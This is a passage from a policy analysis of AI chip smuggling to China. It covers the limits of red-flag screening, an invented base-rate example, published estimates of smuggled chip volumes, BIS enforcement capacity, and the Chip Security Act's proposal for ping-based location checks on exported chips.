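All of these cases became public because somebody found a problem. When we look back through the files, we naturally find warning signs, but we don't see the honest companies that had the same ones. Many start-ups have poor websites and unnamed investors, and many firms give one executive two jobs that should be separate. Unless we know how many of these companies never diverted anything, we can't tell whether a sign distinguishes smugglers from honest buyers.

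The way investigators choose their targets makes this worse. They look for red flags, so the people they catch will tend to have them. Diverters with a respectable history and a convincing data centre may escape notice, and the known cases would then misrepresent diverters as a whole.

Successful checks are also undercounted, because most refused orders probably leave no public trace. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) reports that the alleged smugglers whose supposed Thai end user failed a seller's checks had ordered 750 servers for $170 million, and that their second order, for 500 servers, failed too. The public knows about these refusals only because prosecutors brought charges.

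A fair test of the red flags would start with customers before anyone knows which of them diverted chips. BIS could record the flags for a few hundred buyers, randomly choose some with flags and some without, and visit them all at short notice. Even a small study would provide better evidence of how well the flags predict diversion than another ten prosecutions. A large server maker could do the same with its own customers.

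### An illustrative calculation

Suppose a server maker has 1,000 customers and 5 per cent of them, or 50, divert. A warning sign appears among 80 per cent of the diverters and 20 per cent of the others. These numbers are invented.

The sign then appears in 40 diverters and 190 honest customers, so about 17 per cent of the customers who show it are diverters. The sign more than triples the probability of diversion, but about five out of six customers who show it are honest. The server maker should question all of these customers, though refusing every one would be wrong.

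If a second sign has the same rates and is independent of the first, both signs appear in 32 diverters and 38 honest customers, so the probability that a customer with both is a diverter rises to about 46 per cent. Independent here means that having one sign doesn't make the other more likely, either among diverters or among honest customers.

In practice, warning signs are seldom independent. A company registered last year will probably also have a thin website, no published accounts and no earlier chip purchases, and all of these may reflect the fact that it is new. Suppose that among customers with the first sign, the second appears in 90 per cent of diverters and 60 per cent of the others. That leaves 36 diverters and 114 honest customers, so the second sign raises the probability of diversion only from 17 to 24 per cent. If every customer with the first sign also had the second, the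 probability would stay at 17 per cent. A reviewer who counts red flags will therefore tend to overestimate the risk from new companies.

The strength of a sign depends on how much more common it is among diverters than among honest customers. With the same 5 per cent of diverters and more invented rates:

| Sign | Share of diverters with it | Share of honest customers with it | Probability of diversion |
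|---|---|---|---|
| No advanced chips before October 2022 | 90% | 80% | 6% |
| Order too large for the known business | 80% | 20% | 17% |
| Refusal to allow an inspection | 30% | 1% | 61% |

Most diverters in this table never refuse an inspection, but a customer who does refuse is probably a diverter. A seller can see this sign only if it asks for inspections.

The probability of diversion also depends on the share of customers who divert in the first place. The sign in the first example raises the probability to only 4 per cent if that share is 1 per cent, but to 50 per cent if it is 20 per cent. A seller should therefore worry more about the same sign in a reseller on a known diversion route than in a German car maker.

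A customer that doesn't show a warning sign may still be diverting chips. In the first example, 10 of the 50 diverters don't show the sign, so a seller that investigates only flagged customers will miss a fifth of the diverters.

### How many chips may have been smuggled

No one has published a figure for the share of customers who divert chips. The closest figures are estimates of how many chips have reached China unlawfully.

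| Estimate | Period | Central figure | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000 to 800,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2024 and 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | To the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, measured in 8-bit operations per second. The newer B200 counts as more than two.

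Epoch AI blended two estimates of chip smuggling. The first starts from public allegations of diverted or missing chips, which total almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI reduced this total to allow for false or overstated allegations, then scaled it up for undetected smuggling, and reached a median of about 530,000. The second multiplies the number of black-market vendors in China by the chips each one sells in a year. For 2024, Epoch AI assumed between 38 and 150 vendors, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips. It also allowed for chips that buyers import without a vendor, and reached a median of about 700,000.

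The least certain input is the detection rate. Epoch AI assumes that the public has learned of about a quarter of all diversion, but allows for anything from 10 to 80 per cent. It bases these figures partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, which are only loosely comparable with chip smuggling.

Two unproven cases make up about nine-tenths of the chips on the list of allegations. Supermicro accounts for about 141,000 H100-equivalents and Megaspeed for 111,000. The Megaspeed figure is based on chips missing from an inventory. At Megaspeed's sites, Nvidia counted equipment containing only about 86,000 of the 136,000 or more chips that Megaspeed had reportedly imported. The other 50,000 may have been in transit, in storage or in China, and the model includes the possibility that none of them were diverted.

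In April 2026 the researchers treated the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases as separate because Megaspeed appeared to have other suppliers. The indictment the US Department of Justice announced in December alleges that the Supermicro defendants also diverted servers for Megaspeed. If the two figures overlap, the total is too high. But the list leaves out TSMC's dies for Huawei, which have more raw computing power than the 660,000 H100s in the central estimate.

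The think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) also extrapolated from known cases in its older estimate. It estimated that smuggled chips made up between 1 and 40 per cent of the AI training capacity China acquired in 2024, with a median of 10 per cent. The three estimates are closely related, so they support one another less than they seem to. ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI used the CNAS method for its black-market estimate.

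Totals based only on prosecutions are lower and can mislead in a different way. *Four DOJ Cases Trace Nvidia Chip Smuggling to China* (Dennis, 2026) gives a total of about $974 million for four US cases. That total includes $160 million for Hao Global, which received well under half of what it ordered, and the figure for another case is based on wire payments instead of the value of the chips.

The central estimate of 660,000 is about 3 per cent of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI. The share of customers who divert chips may differ, and it is probably much higher among small intermediaries in Southeast Asia. This is because a few huge American cloud companies buy a large share of all AI chips and have little reason to smuggle them. For these intermediaries, the 5 per cent in the invented example may be too low.

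### What BIS can check

BIS could reduce this uncertainty by visiting more buyers, but it has few people for this work. In September 2024 its enforcement chief, Matthew Axelrod, said that it had about 11 officers overseas, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Wish List Includes More Agents Overseas, Better Analytical Tools, Official Says* (2024). These officers check every kind of controlled product, not only AI chips. To supplement them, BIS sometimes sent agents from the United States to carry out inspections.

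BIS has grown, but much of the growth was outside export controls. GAO, the congressional audit office, found that BIS grew from 403 funded positions in 2013 to 585 in 2024 and had no long-term workforce plan. According to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs Better Communication About Export Licenses With Other Agencies* (2025), 104 of the 182 new positions went to an office that protects American communications networks. Export enforcement had 247 positions in 2024, and the licensing division had gained just one since 2013.

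BIS has asked Congress for $450 million for fiscal year 2027, up from $235 million. Mondaq reports that the money would pay for 290 more enforcement agents and 40 more export control officers abroad. That would be a large improvement, though about 50 officers would still have to cover the whole world.

The Commerce Department's inspector general distinguishes two kinds of end-use check, pre-licence checks and post-shipment verifications (Commerce Department OIG 2026). A pre-licence check is more useful for preventing diversion because it happens before the chips ship, but it normally requires a licence application. Many sales to Southeast Asia have required a licence only since November 2026. The new requirement gives BIS a chance to visit before shipment, but it also means the same staff must review more applications.

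In the invented example, 230 of the server maker's 1,000 customers show one sign and 70 show two. BIS might manage to visit 70 sites for one large seller, but not 230 for every seller. It would make sense for sellers to question every customer who shows a sign, inspect the large buyers whose answers remain doubtful, and report the worst cases to BIS. This depends on sellers checking honestly, which is the weak point in several of the cases.

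More visits would not speed up decisions. BIS took 17 months to list Megaspeed after inspecting it. David Rybicki, the defence lawyer, told Gerut that most export investigations take years. Prosecutors may need that long, but sales to a suspicious buyer can be temporarily halted before an indictment.

### Would location checks in chips be better evidence?

The Chip Security Act would require exported AI chips to have a way to show whether anyone has diverted them. The bill cleared the House Foreign Affairs Committee in March 2026, a week after the Supermicro indictment, by a vote of 42 to 0, according to wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act*. Congressional leaders have since added it to the annual defence bill, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026). The text came out on 8 December, and the House could vote the same week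 (Shepardson and Freifeld, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, 2026). The Act was not law as of 9 December, but its chances are good because Congress passes a defence bill every year.

The best-known method is ping-based location verification. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a message, the chip replies using a secret key that identifies it, and the server measures the delay. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that replies to a server in Singapore within five milliseconds is at most 750 kilometres away. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds.

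A fast reply is therefore strong evidence that the chip is not in China, but a slow reply is weaker evidence that the chip is there, because a congested network or an indirect cable route can delay even a message from a nearby city. The test also can't identify the building the chip is in or the person using it.

Location checks would have been most useful in the server cases. If Company-1's servers had been responding from Southeast Asia before spring 2025 and then stopped, Supermicro could have noticed within days, without relying on leases or an auditor arranged by the Taiwan office. The same applies to the servers that Earthmade allegedly sent through Malaysia. Megaspeed's crates are a harder case because a chip without power can't respond, but a customer would struggle to explain why 50,000 expensive chips hadn't responded for months.

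Location checks would not have helped with TSMC, which made dies for a processor that Huawei designed. They would also miss a Chinese company that rents chips in Malaysia.

Unlike an end-user certificate, a ping provides evidence from the chip itself, and the seller can repeat the test every day. Signing a false form would be much easier for a smuggler than making a chip in Shenzhen respond as quickly as one in Johor. A smuggler could defeat the test mainly by stealing the chip's key or tampering with its software, so the test is only as reliable as the chip's protection of both.

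Engineers disagree less about whether chip tracking is possible than the public debate suggests. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the requirements, says Nvidia's staff told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this" (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Foster has nothing in writing from them, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

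False alarms are a more serious practical objection. Dunlap, a former BIS agent, told Export Compliance Daily (2025) that companies were not ready for such features and that BIS would waste time investigating each report. He preferred better paperwork, supply-chain tracing and end-use checks. If the system covered a million chips and 1 per cent of those not diverted failed to respond in a given week, it would raise about 10,000 false alarms that week, far more than BIS could investigate. But network faults usually end quickly, so the seller could ignore short gaps and look for whole orders that stop responding for a month. The seller could do most of this sorting before BIS became involved.

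The cost of location tracking is uncertain. *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*, a June 2026 article, explains that sellers could use special hardware or software that runs on existing chips. Even at $50 a chip, the system would cost only 0.2 per cent of the price of a $25,000 processor. Sellers could lose more than that if foreign buyers choose untracked chips from another country. The article reports that some industry groups fear this, while companies that support the bill strongly dispute it. Supporters also argue that tracking could increase exports, because officials would be more willing to allow sales to countries such as Malaysia.

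A ping does not need to read a customer's data, which limits the privacy risk. But a record of all the chips would show how much computing power each company has and roughly where it is, and competitors and foreign governments would like to have that information. The seller could limit the harm by keeping the results itself and sending BIS only the failures it can't explain.

Nvidia's public position on security is "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." *The Chip Security Act*, by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, responds that the bill forbids such features. But the passage it quotes only prevents the law from being read as *requiring* a mechanism that hinders the chip, such as a kill switch. Nvidia could leave such features out, but the passage does not ban them, and a foreign buyer who distrusts American chips might want a ban. Any new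 software that handles secret keys could also contain a flaw that attackers exploit, so outside experts should test it before it goes into millions of chips.

The bill may not lead to pings at all. The committee's March version would also let Commerce accept periodic audits at the customer's site, and the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) would have let American companies certify that they still controlled their own chips. The March version gives Commerce up to a year to impose the requirement. Rehman, a blogger who admits to having no legal training, objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) that a year is too long and that "periodic" audits need not be random or at short notice. The objection about audits is a good one, because if Commerce chooses scheduled visits, sellers could satisfy the law with the kind of inspection that the Supermicro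 defendants allegedly staged.
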